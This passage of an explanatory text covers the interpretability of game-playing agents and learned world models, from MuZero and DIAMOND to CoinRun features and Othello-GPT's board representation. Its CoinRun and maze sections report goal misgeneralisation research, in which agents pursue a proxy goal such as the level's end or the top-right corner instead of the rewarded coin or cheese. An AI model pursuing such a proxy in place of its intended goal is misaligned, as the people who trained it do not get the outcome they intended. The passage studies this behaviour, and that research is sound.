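The choice of probe mattered most in DIAMOND. In one of its later layers, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position scored −0.27 and a nonlinear probe scored 0.91. A researcher who used only linear probes would have concluded that this layer no longer encoded that position.

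Zhang also intervened on IRIS by pushing the activations of one layer along the probe's direction and measuring how much the predicted codes changed. The correlation between the size of the push and the size of the change was 0.97 for the paddle and for both coordinates of the ball. Zhang concludes that the simulator uses these representations, but the correlation is limited evidence for this because a bigger push in almost any direction tends to change the output more, and the study has no comparison with random directions. The study also didn't measure whether the predicted ball moved the right way. A stronger test would be to push the activations towards "ball further left" and check that the next frame has the ball further left and the bricks where they were.

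### From the simulator to the agent

Even a perfect result on that test would apply only to the simulator, which is trained on frames and has to put the ball in the right place to generate them well. The agent that practises in DIAMOND is a separate network, trained for reward, that receives the generated pictures but not the simulator's activations. It might compute the ball's position, or only something cruder that is enough to choose between up and down. Probing the simulator cannot show which it computes, and neither can a theorem, discussed later with Sokoban, that sufficiently general agents must learn some model of their world.

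An agent's policy and its learned simulator can also differ widely in quality. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, rebuilt five agents that train in learned simulators, then froze each simulator and trained a new policy from scratch inside it. Pong scores run from −21 to 21. In the real game, the original DIAMOND agent averaged 19.7, while the new policy trained in its simulator averaged −9.6. For STORM, another of the five, the average fell from 18.7 to −21.0. When an outside policy controlled the simulated games, balls vanished or reversed direction for no reason, and in DIAMOND the player's paddle disappeared.

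These failures are compatible with the probe's score of 0.98 for the ball in Pong. The probe reads the ball's position from activations produced by a real frame, whereas a simulator running on its own also has to move the ball correctly through hundreds of frames it generated itself. Lu and colleagues suggest that the original agents did well because their simulators kept learning from fresh play and only had to be accurate in situations close to those the agent was currently encountering. Results from freezing the simulators partway through training supported this explanation for some agents but not others.

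The ball does affect how useful a simulator is. When Lu and colleagues penalized the simulators during training for errors on the ball's pixels, policies trained in four of the five simulators scored 5.8 to 12.0 points higher on average, though all stayed far below 21.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, separated position from motion more cleanly in a task where a controller must swing a pole upright on a moving cart. They gave a planner the system's exact state and added noise only to the predicted movements. Probes of the state stayed at an R² of 1 while the reward fell.

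### MuZero's hidden states

In MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, the learned model is part of the agent, and nothing in its training refers to the appearance of the screen or board. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe three connected networks:

s⁰ = h(observations)
rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)
pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

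The first function turns recent frames or positions into a hidden state s⁰, a list of numbers. The second, g, takes a hidden state and a possible action a, and returns a predicted reward r and the next hidden state. The third computes a policy p and a value v from any hidden state. The tree search explores continuations by applying g repeatedly instead of using the game's real rules. In training, MuZero follows a recorded game for five steps, and the loss adds up the errors in reward, value and policy at each step.

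The hidden state therefore has "no semantics of environment state attached to it", as Schrittwieser and colleagues put it. If two screens differ only in some decoration that never affects reward or the best move, MuZero can give them the same hidden state without playing any worse. A low probe score for the decoration would not indicate a defect in the model. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) argues more generally that the same probe cannot evaluate both a state built for forecasting and one built for making decisions.

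The hidden states can still resemble the game. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained MuZero with a hidden state of only four numbers on a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. When they plotted the hidden states, the grid of real positions and speeds was largely recognisable, but stretched so that states of similar value lay together. They also compared the hidden states that h computed from real observations with those that g predicted for the same moves. The two sets lay in different regions, since nothing in the training required them to agree. A probe fitted to states from h may therefore fail on states from g, which the search mostly uses.

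*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) added a decoder that redraws the screen or board from the hidden state. The decoded stones were mostly accurate for Go on a small board and for Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game. In Breakout the ball was missing from the decoded picture, although the agent scored 359 points on average and so almost certainly responds to the ball in some way. The missing ball is weak evidence that the hidden state doesn't represent it, because the ball covers very few pixels and leaving it out adds little to the decoder's error.

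Guei and colleagues trained the decoder together with MuZero, so training rewarded hidden states that preserve the picture. The clear Go boards show what a network trained this way can store while playing about as well as an ordinary MuZero, which may store less.

Errors grew as the model predicted further ahead, especially in the Atari games. In Gomoku, the search sometimes continued past the end of the game, where there were no legal positions for the model's states to match. The boards decoded from these states became blurry, but the value still matched the winner for about ten more steps, so "who won" was still a good label for what the states contained.

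He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, found that the reward predictions of MuZero's learned model were also worse for moves the agent was unlikely to make. When they removed the learned policy and value from the search, so that it relied on the learned model alone, the search failed completely in Breakout. The learned policy normally keeps the search near familiar play, so saying that MuZero "has learned the rules of Breakout" would overstate what its model can do.

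### Edits that have to last

In all these simulators, each predicted state feeds into the next, so a test that changes the activations and checks only the next prediction cannot show whether the change will persist, fade or damage later predictions. In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore made one edit, let the simulator continue unaided for eight steps and compared the result with an unedited run that had the same actions and random noise. They tested DIAMOND, STORM and DreamerV3 on CoinRun, the survival game Crafter and a task of balancing a pole on a cart.

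One type of edit replaced the simulator's activations with those computed from the real next frame. In a CoinRun example with STORM, this raised the accuracy of the predicted terrain from 72.2 to 96.4 percent. Eight steps later, the advantage had shrunk from 24 points to 9, with accuracy at 70.0 percent against 61.3 in the unedited run. Averaged over the eight steps, these edits helped in all nine combinations of simulator and task, but in five of them the benefit shrank over the run.

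Real future frames are not available in ordinary use, so Yao, Wang and colleagues also tried ten methods that must infer the edit. Two used directions from probes, and another adapted the low-rank method of Liu and Chen. In eight of the nine combinations of simulator and task, even the best of these methods had less lasting benefit than the real activations. One probe-based edit to DIAMOND immediately improved the pole task by 0.16 points but made the following steps worse by 0.13. Many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Across the 90 combinations of method, simulator and task, 25 edits that had helped on validation data did harm on new test data.

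An edit can also make the current frame worse but improve later predictions. The researchers trained one method to improve the next four predictions instead of the current one. On the pole task in STORM, its edits lowered the quality of the edited frame by 1.21 points but raised the average over the next eight steps by 0.75, so they would have looked like failures in a single-step test.

To find out where an edit's effect survived, the researchers waited one step and then restored parts of the simulator's state to their unedited values. In DIAMOND, restoring the newest generated frame removed most of the later effect. In DreamerV3, the effect depended on the recurrent memory and largely survived when they restored only the part of the state they had edited. In STORM, both the current state and the stored history carried the effect. A label may therefore fit one set of activations when the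 edit is made, but a step later the information that affects future frames may be elsewhere.

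## CoinRun and a maze game: labelled objects and the goal the agent pursues

The Atari saliency maps marked areas of the screen. In a 2020 study of CoinRun, Jacob Hilton and colleagues looked inside the network for features that respond to objects. They gave the features names such as "coin" and "buzzsaw obstacle", and tested two of the names by editing the network's weights. Other researchers then moved the coin, and the agent ran past it, so evidence that a network detects coins doesn't show that the agent seeks them.

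### Finding features to name

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to test how agents cope with levels they have not seen before. The character starts at the far left, and the only coin, which is the only source of reward, lies at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the level. A program generates the levels at random, so an agent can train on any number of them.

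Hilton's team trained a convolutional network for about 2 billion time steps. It receives one frame of 64 by 64 pixels at a time and has no memory, but two small squares in the top left corner of the frame show how fast the character is moving. The network outputs a probability for each of nine actions and a single value. Because only the coin earns a reward, the value is roughly the chance of completing the level, reduced a little for delay. The trained agent failed about one level in 200.

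The team concentrated on the third of five convolutional layers, where features were easiest to interpret. This layer has 32 channels. A channel is a grid of activations computed with the same weights at every position, so one channel might be high wherever there is a coin. To find out which activations mattered, the team used attribution, which estimates how much each activation adds to the value output or takes away from it:

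attribution = A ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA) dα

Here A is the list of the layer's activations, F is the part of the network that computes the value from them, and ∇F is how sensitive the value is to each one. As α goes from 0 to 1, the activations rise together from zero to their actual levels. The attributions add up to the value minus F(0), the value the network would give if every activation in the layer were zero. For example, if F = 0.5 + 0.1 × (coin activation) − 0.05 × (buzzsaw activation), and these activations are 3 and 2, the value is 0.7. The attributions are +0.3 and −0.1, which add up to 0.2, the difference between 0.7 and F(0) = 0.5.

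Non-negative matrix factorisation then reduced the 32 channels to a handful of features. The team put the attributions from a few thousand frames into a table X, with a row for each screen position in each frame and a column for each channel, and approximated it as

X ≈ WH

where H has only a few rows and neither W nor H contains negative numbers. Each row of H is a mix of channels that tend to matter together, and W records how strongly each mix is present at each position. In practice, most of the mixes were close to a single channel.

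The factorisation doesn't name the features, so the researchers labelled each one by hand after looking at the image patches where it was strongest. Some labels were tentative, such as "Left end of platform or bottom/right of screen?". Even the label "coin" was incomplete, because that feature also responded strongly to the square in the top left corner when the square was white, which means the character is running right at full speed. Later layers could distinguish the square from a coin by position, since coins never appear in the left half of the frame.

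### Checking the names

Hilton's team searched for moments when the game went much better or worse than the value output had predicted. They found two brief errors, which they called hallucinations. In one, the value jumped from 95 to 98 percent for a single time step because the network registered a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, as a coin. In the other, the value fell from 94 to 85 percent when the network registered the grey-blue character, crouching against a mottled background, as a buzzsaw. A real buzzsaw was also in view, but the false one had the larger effect.

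Both errors are consistent with the labels, since the value rose when the network detected a coin that wasn't there and fell when it detected a buzzsaw that wasn't there. But these are only two cases, explained after the fact, and the errors were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour. Repainting the background shape and running the network again would have been a stronger test.

Editing the weights produced better evidence. The team removed a feature's direction from the activations before the next layer used them. They applied the formula from amnesic probing, but built it permanently into the weights. They then ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded the percentage it failed from each cause.

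| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Without the "enemy moving left" feature | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with buzzsaws made invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The two edits act as controls for each other, because each edit removed one direction from the same layer but they caused collisions with different objects. The rise in collisions with enemies moving right is unsurprising, because enemies can turn round.

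The bottom row shows how often the agent fails when it cannot see buzzsaws. Making them invisible raised buzzsaw failures by 31.83 percentage points and the edit raised them by 12.39, so the edit removed about 39 percent of the agent's ability to avoid them. Repeating the procedure raised this to around 50 percent at most before other abilities suffered. The network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws. It has no connections that skip a layer, so the information had to pass through this layer in channels that the researchers had labelled as something else or not at all. The feature can fairly be called a buzzsaw detector, but it is not the only one. The 39 percent measures the loss in avoiding buzzsaws, not in detecting them, and an agent that detects a buzzsaw slightly late may still jump over it.

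### Does varied training make features easier to name?

Hilton's team noticed that the layer with nameable features represented objects, which the level generator also varied. They proposed the diversity hypothesis: features that people can interpret usually arise at a given level of abstraction, such as that of objects, if and only if training varies enough at that level. An agent trained on only a few game levels can memorise them, for example by tracking how many steps remain until the end, so it doesn't need a general coin feature.

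To test this, they trained agents on seven different numbers of levels, with two agents for each number. For eight features per agent, two researchers independently judged whether the feature consistently responded to the same kind of object and whether its effect on the value made sense. The table averages results over the two agents, and interpretability scores over the two researchers as well.

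| Training levels | New levels completed (%) | Features judged interpretable (%) | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0 | 20.0 | 3.75 to 52.5 |
| 300 | 67.3 | 12.8 | 6.25 to 22.5 |
| 1,000 | 74.2 | 14.4 | 10 to 21.25 |
| 3,000 | 90.1 | 35.0 | 23.75 to 45 |
| 10,000 | 97.5 | 68.1 | 53.75 to 90 |
| 30,000 | 98.8 | 84.7 | 75 to 90 |
| 100,000 | 99.3 | 83.8 | 70 to 96.25 |

The trend is strong from 1,000 levels upwards, but the scoring was rough. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one judge scored the features 52.5 percent interpretable and the other 8.75 percent. The judges weren't told how many levels an agent had trained on, but they could partly guess it from how smoothly the value rose. They also stopped scoring once the trend looked clear. Hilton and colleagues called the results illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

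Nobody seems to have repeated this comparison. The closest later evidence is in Filan's 2024 thesis, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, which studied networks trained to predict CoinRun's reward rather than to play the game. The networks made small errors on ordinary test frames, but interpretability tools indicated that they did not adequately represent the relevant objects, and they mispredicted reward badly on unfamiliar images. After Filan adjusted one frame step by step to raise the prediction, the frame looked like random pixels and the network predicted a reward of 1,401, though the coin is worth 10. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because Filan's networks had a different task from the agents, but it suggests that randomly generated levels and good test scores don't guarantee features that people can name.

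CoinRun's platforms and enemies changed from level to level, but the coin was always at the end. Hilton's team found that this sometimes gave their attributions the wrong sign. In their toy example, the value should rise by 2 percent when the end of a level comes into view. The network could add 1 percent for the coin and 1 percent for the long wall behind it, or add 3 percent for the coin and subtract 1 percent for the wall. Both solutions give the same value in training, so the reward favours neither.

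### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with the coin in its usual place at the end of the level, then tested them with the coin at a random spot that the character could reach. The agents still dodged enemies and cleared gaps, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent in a new situation keeps its abilities but pursues something other than what it was rewarded for. It differs from an ordinary failure, in which the agent gets stuck or dies.

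The agents often hit the coin by accident, so a raw success rate is misleading. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that a standard agent in *CoinRun* collected the moved coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 levels. A program that only chose at random between running and jumping to the right collected it in 55.50 percent. The agent's advantage was only 8 percent of the gap between the program's rate and a perfect score. They suggest that even this small advantage may come from avoiding hazards. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it.

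Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would run into an invisible coin. Their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than this baseline implied, so it may not have been entirely indifferent to coins. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced how often the agent missed it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that spreading the coins over the last 20 percent of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

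An agent can also learn to seek the coin without any reward in the new levels. Armstrong and colleagues used a proprietary method to compare frames from the altered game with rewarded and unrewarded frames from the original. The method produced two candidate rules for what had earned the reward, one matching the coin and the other matching the end of the level. After a person picked the coin rule and the agent trained on it, the agent collected the coin in 71.70 percent of levels.

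"Reach the end of the level" is a human label for what the standard agent does, but other labels fit the training levels equally well. The agent might be heading for the wall where the coin used to be, or just moving right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right, but the value output was highest just before the wall. The policy therefore fits the label "move right", while the value output fits "close to the end wall", even though both are part of the same network and were trained on the same reward.

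Calling either one a "goal" needs its own justification. Langosco and colleagues proposed testing whether a path is more probable for an agent pursuing some reward than for a fixed policy with no particular aim. They calculated both as negative log probabilities in a small grid world, where a lower score means a better prediction. For an agent that competently went to the goal's old location, the goal description scored 14.1 and the fixed policy 30. For an agent that had memorised one route and could not find its way elsewhere, the scores were 72 and 69, so assuming a goal did not improve the prediction. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger games, and they did not apply it to CoinRun.

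### Detecting a coin without seeking it

In the forum post *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) used moved coins to check the feature that Hilton's team had named "coin". They first confirmed that the published agent also ignored moved coins, then applied the same interpretability tools to levels with moved coins. The coin generally no longer had positive attribution, and no single feature picked it out. Several features had coins among their strongest examples, but mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground. They concluded that the network was sensitive to the coin in some way they could not identify.

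Hilton agreed in a reply that the agent is best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but raised several problems with the analysis of the features. The published agent was trained on the original CoinRun, whose frames include the speed squares, while the altered levels came from a later version without them, so the frames differed from the training frames in more than the position of the coin. The analysis also used the altered levels both to choose which directions to look at and to measure their attribution. The old coin direction might still have contributed to the value there, but too weakly to be chosen. If its contribution had fallen, the cause could be that the direction responded less to coins in unusual places or that later layers used it less. Hilton thought both were probably true, and suggested keeping the directions found in ordinary levels and measuring their attribution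 in the altered ones.

His last point applies to any feature named from its strongest examples. One feature in the 2020 study had the label "buzzsaw obstacle or platform", and all its example images contained buzzsaws. In ordinary play, it often fired on platforms without buzzsaws. A slightly stronger response to buzzsaws is enough to cause this. Suppose a feature's activation is 5 at a plain platform and 6 at a platform with a buzzsaw, and 60 of the 3,000 platforms in a sample have buzzsaws. The twenty strongest examples will all show buzzsaws, although 98 percent of the platforms that activate the feature have none. Researchers can avoid the problem by drawing examples from the whole range of activations, or by scoring the name against a rule on every position, as they later did for Leela Chess Zero.

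A network "detects coins" if some activation depends on whether a coin is present, ideally wherever the coin is. It "seeks coins" if its policy changes with the coin's position so as to bring the character to it. A network trained on CoinRun could plausibly detect coins without seeking them, because a coin reliably indicated that the level was almost over, and a network can use that to predict success without using the coin to decide where to move.

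CoinRun agents seem to differ even in whether they use the coin to forecast reward. Langosco and colleagues compared their agent's value output on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view, and found no discernible difference. In Hilton's agent, a false coin raised the value by 3 points. These results don't contradict each other, because the two agents had different architectures and trained on different versions of the game, and the false coin appeared beside a wall. But a finding about one CoinRun agent's coin feature may not hold for another.

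### Cheese and corners in a maze

In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent, shown as a mouse, to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. Letting the cheese appear in a larger region during training helped, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. *Patterning* (2026) suggests that training may favour "go to the corner" because it is a simpler policy than "go to the cheese". *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a simplified version of the maze to study how to prevent agents from learning the wrong goal.

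Features other than location can also stand in for the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 cases, so "yellow thing" described its target better than "line". *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests how agents respond to unfamiliar goals in small mazes where the goals are coloured shapes. Green objects, circles and hollow diamonds appear only in the tests.

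Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of the cheese agents, a network with 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million weights. During its training, the cheese was somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. They then ran it in 5,239 mazes where the cheese was outside that block and the route to the cheese split from the route to the top right corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of these mazes, so unlike the CoinRun agent, it responded to the object it was rewarded for reaching.

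Three distances predicted with 82.4 percent accuracy which way the mouse would go: the distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network pursues several goals depending on context, and that seeing cheese nearby activates one of them. The straight-line distance is interesting because the choices of an agent that planned its route would depend only on the number of steps. But leaving it out lowers the accuracy by just 0.7 points, and in similar agents trained with other cheese regions its effect was sometimes zero. The statistics would also fit a single habit of heading for the corner and turning aside for cheese that is close enough.

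A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations. Mini and colleagues looked at these channels and found 11 with high activations at the position of the cheese. They tested the label "cheese-tracking" by replacing these channels' activations with ones from another maze. If the channels represent only where the cheese is, activations from any maze with the cheese in the same place should have the same effect. At the fork, the most probable move changed in 11 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40 percent when it was in a different place.

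A second comparison was less favourable to the label. Mini and colleagues replaced the labelled channels' activations with those from another maze and averaged the change in move probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes. The change was 0.88 percent when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes and 1.26 percent when the other maze's cheese was placed at random. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the changes were 0.60 and 0.54 percent. As expected, the position of the cheese mattered only in the labelled channels. But most of the effect of replacing their activations remained when the position stayed the same, so these channels probably carry other information too. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the results are weaker than they would expect from the label.

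### Redirecting the mouse

Mini and colleagues then removed the cheese and raised one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in one of the 11 channels, to +5.5. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure this, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct path to the chosen square. The average over all squares was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11. These figures are per step, so the probability of following a whole path is much lower. With a mean of 0.65 on a ten-step path, the mouse would reach the square without a detour only about once in 75 attempts.

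Redirecting the mouse worked best near the path from the start to the top right corner and less well further from it. When the activations were copied from mazes with cheese in the bottom right, the mouse usually still went to the top right. Real cheese placed on a square attracted the mouse more strongly than any of the edits, so, as with the buzzsaws, the labelled channels were not the only way the object affected the network's moves.

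Another experiment helps show whether the network represents a wish for cheese or just the cheese's location. Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the layer's activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector while the agent played made it much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. If the vector represented how strongly the agent is drawn to cheese, adding it should have strengthened the attraction, unless that was already at its maximum. Subtracting the vector mostly had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze. The vector is therefore better described as representing where the cheese is than how much the agent wants it.

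### Several targets in one network

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, describes a search for similar channels in Heist, a related maze game. The player must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, before reaching a gem. The small network had five convolutional layers, was modelled on Hilton's design, and was trained on an unlimited supply of levels.

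In the later layers, no channel was specific to a particular key. When the researcher swapped only the object at the end of a corridor, the same channels responded at different strengths. Sparse autoencoders trained on two of the layers did not separate the objects either. Linear probes could still identify the current target object with up to 99.3 percent accuracy, so the layers encoded the target, but not with one feature per object. This complicates the diversity hypothesis, because the agent was trained on endless levels, yet its later layers did not divide up the game as a person would.

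Adding the same number to every activation in a layer changed which object the agent pursued. In a cross-shaped maze with one object in each arm and no locks, the unedited agent took the blue key first 93 percent of the time. With 4.8 added to every activation in the last convolutional layer, it went for the green key 94 percent of the time. The red key was harder to select, and the agent went for it 52 percent of the time when 5.8 was subtracted. One proposed explanation is that strongly negative activations mark areas the agent has yet to visit and return towards zero as it collects each object, so raising them all imitates a later stage of the game. This does not explain why lowering them should lead the agent to the red key.

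A test with less extreme activations supports part of this account. Setting activations to zero over three arms of the cross sent the agent to the fourth arm every time. When the researcher shuffled the objects, the agent avoided the zeroed areas whatever they contained. For these channels, "somewhere still to go" is a better label than "blue key". The two are easy to confuse in ordinary play because the keys always come in the same order and the next place to go is nearly always where the next key is.

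## Othello-GPT: finding the board inside a model trained on moves

The networks in CoinRun and the maze games received pictures of the objects that researchers labelled. Othello-GPT receives only moves, so if its activations contain the board, the network must have computed it from those moves. Researchers first found the board with nonlinear probes but not with linear ones, and concluded that the network represented it in a complicated form. The linear probes failed because their labels didn't match what the network represents, which is whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. A linear probe can read this almost perfectly.

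### A game in which discs change colour

Two players, black and white, play Othello on an eight-by-eight board. The game starts with white discs on D4 and E5 and black discs on D5 and E4. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reduces the rules for a legal move to three conditions: the square must be empty, it must be the player's turn, and the new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A player who cannot trap any discs passes, and whoever has more discs at the end wins.

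A game might begin like this:

| Move | Discs that change colour |
|---|---|
| Black F5 | E5 turns black |
| White D6 | D5 turns white |
| Black C3 | D4 turns black |
| White G5 | E5 and F5 turn white |

After the moves F5, D6, C3 and G5, the disc that black placed on F5 is white, and the one on E5 has changed colour twice. The move list does not include these changes. An ordinary program would find the colours by replaying the moves in order, but a network with eight layers cannot update a board sixty times in sequence.

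In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained such a network, an eight-layer transformer, on 20 million games. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, which are occupied from the start. Each token begins as 512 random numbers that training adjusts, so nothing in the input indicates that two squares are neighbours. For each move in the list, every layer adds to that move's 512 numbers, using information from that move and the ones before it. After the last layer, the network uses the latest move's numbers to compute a probability for each possible next move.

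The players in the 20 million games chose at random among their legal moves. The best possible prediction therefore divides the probability equally among all legal moves, good and bad. Othello-GPT was trained to predict moves, not to win, so its activations may contain nothing a player would call strategy.

Othello-GPT's most probable move was illegal in 0.01 percent of test positions, compared with 93.29 percent for the same network before training. To check whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy, leaving out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate rose only to 0.02 percent. A copy trained on about 112,000 championship games, in which the players were trying to win, predicted an illegal move 5.17 percent of the time.

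These figures count only the top prediction. Cao and colleagues added up the probability the network gives to all illegal moves. The total stays low for most of the game but climbs to 7.1 percent by move 58.

### The first probes

Li and colleagues trained probes on each layer to label every square "black", "white" or "empty". Their nonlinear probes had one hidden layer. The table shows the percentage of squares each probe mislabeled.

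| Layer | Linear, trained network | Linear, untrained network | Nonlinear, trained network | Nonlinear, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9 | 26.7 | 11.3 | 25.5 |
| 2 | 20.5 | 27.1 | 7.5 | 25.4 |
| 3 | 20.4 | 27.6 | 4.8 | 25.5 |
| 4 | 20.6 | 28.0 | 3.4 | 25.8 |
| 5 | 21.1 | 28.3 | 2.4 | 26.0 |
| 6 | 21.6 | 28.5 | 1.8 | 26.2 |
| 7 | 22.2 | 28.7 | 1.7 | 26.2 |
| 8 | 23.1 | 28.9 | 4.6 | 26.4 |

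The linear probes' error rates never fell below 20 percent and were only slightly lower on the trained network than on the untrained one. The nonlinear probes had error rates as low as 1.7 percent. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but in a form that is "nonlinear in an essential way".

The last column, which shows probes on an untrained network, is an important control. An untrained network's activations still contain traces of the moves, so a sufficiently powerful probe could recover the moves and compute the board itself. These probes got about a quarter of the squares wrong, so the trained network must have done much of the computation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that the network may not have done all of it. The control does not rule this out, because a probe that cannot compute the board from the moves might still complete a half-finished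 computation.

### Editing the board

Li and colleagues then tested whether the network uses what the probes had found. They took a partial game, picked a square, say a white disc on E6, and changed the activations until the probe's output for that square was "black". Each small step was

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

where x is the list of 512 activations at the latest move, α sets the size of the step, and L measures how far the probe's output is from the board they wanted. Training uses steps like this to change weights. Here the weights stayed fixed and the activations changed.

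*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) explains that editing one layer has a limited effect because the activations at earlier moves still reflect the true board, and later layers bring that information back in. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the edit in every layer from the fourth to the eighth. Starting earlier disturbed layers that had not yet computed the board, while editing only the last layers left the network too little computation to turn the new board into new moves.

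They scored each edit against the legal moves on the altered board. If there were N legal moves, they took the network's N most probable moves and counted both the illegal moves included and the legal ones missed. For example, if the altered board has five legal moves and the network's top five include four of them and one illegal move, that counts as two errors. The average was 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. Errors always come in pairs under this scoring, so at most 6% of the edited cases contained any.

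Another 1,000 test cases used boards that no legal game can reach. The edit worked at least as well on them, leaving 0.06 errors compared with 2.59 without it. The model could not have learned replies to these boards in training, so its later layers must apply something like the trapping rule to whatever board the activations represent. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026), which searched exhaustively for legal games leading to each altered board, also found that edits in standard Othello work about equally well whether or not such a game exists. In a variant without flipping, one editing method failed on unreachable boards but succeeded when the researchers fitted it only to positions at the same point in the game, so the failure came from the method rather than from the boards being unreachable.

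Li and colleagues also used the edits to make a new kind of saliency map. For each square, they changed the disc's colour in the activations and recorded how much the probability of the predicted move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the one trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one might expect if its predictions depend on what makes a move good. These maps come from changing a labelled fact about the game rather than blurring part of an Atari screen, so they show more directly which facts the prediction depends on. They can still miss relevant squares when a move traps discs along two lines, because changing one line leaves the move legal and so neither line stands out.

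### Black and white, or mine and yours

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda doubted that the network stored the board in a nonlinear form. He writes in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that the first clue was a set of units that fired on every other move. Unit 1393 in layer 5 responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 when black was to move, but to the opposite colours when white was to move. In both cases, D1 held an opponent's disc and E2 held one of the current player's own.

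Nanda then trained a linear probe only on positions with black to move, and it read the board almost perfectly. It also worked fairly well with white to move if he swapped its answers for black and white. The network seemed to represent each disc as "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "yours" (belonging to the opponent).

This explains why the linear colour probes failed. Let p be 1 if black is to move, and let m be 1 if the disc is "mine". Apart from the occasional pass, p depends on whether the number of moves so far is even or odd.

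| Black to move (p) | Disc is "mine" (m) | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | black |
| 1 | 0 | white |
| 0 | 1 | white |
| 0 | 0 | black |

The disc is white when exactly one of p and m is 1, a relation called exclusive-or. Suppose the activations contain p and m as separate directions, and a linear probe classifies the disc as white when ap + bm + c is above zero. The two middle rows require a + c > 0 and b + c > 0, so a + b + 2c must be above zero. The top and bottom rows require a + b + c ≤ 0 and c ≤ 0, so a + b + 2c must be zero or less. No choice of a, b and c satisfies both.

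A nonlinear probe has no such difficulty. With two hidden units it can compute

max(0, p − m) + max(0, m − p)

which is 1 for a white disc and 0 for a black one. Nanda guessed that Li's probes had learned something of this kind. A later result supports the guess, since it shows that p is also easy to read. Baldwin, in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, trained a similar network on 5 million games and found that a linear probe could tell whose turn it was with over 99 percent accuracy.

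The linear probes' scores also fit this account. Averaged over a whole game, a little under half of the squares are empty. A probe that identified every empty square but guessed the colour of each disc at random would be right about 73 percent of the time, not far from what the linear colour probes achieved.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, compared the labels on 1,000 new games. Guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game was right 61.8 percent of the time. At their best layers, a linear probe for colour reached 75.0 percent accuracy, a nonlinear probe for colour 98.7 percent, and a linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" 99.6 percent. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own networks and found almost the same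 contrast, with about 75 percent accuracy for colour in every layer and up to 99.5 percent for "mine" and "yours". *MetaOthello* (2026) extended the result to networks trained on variants of Othello with different rules.

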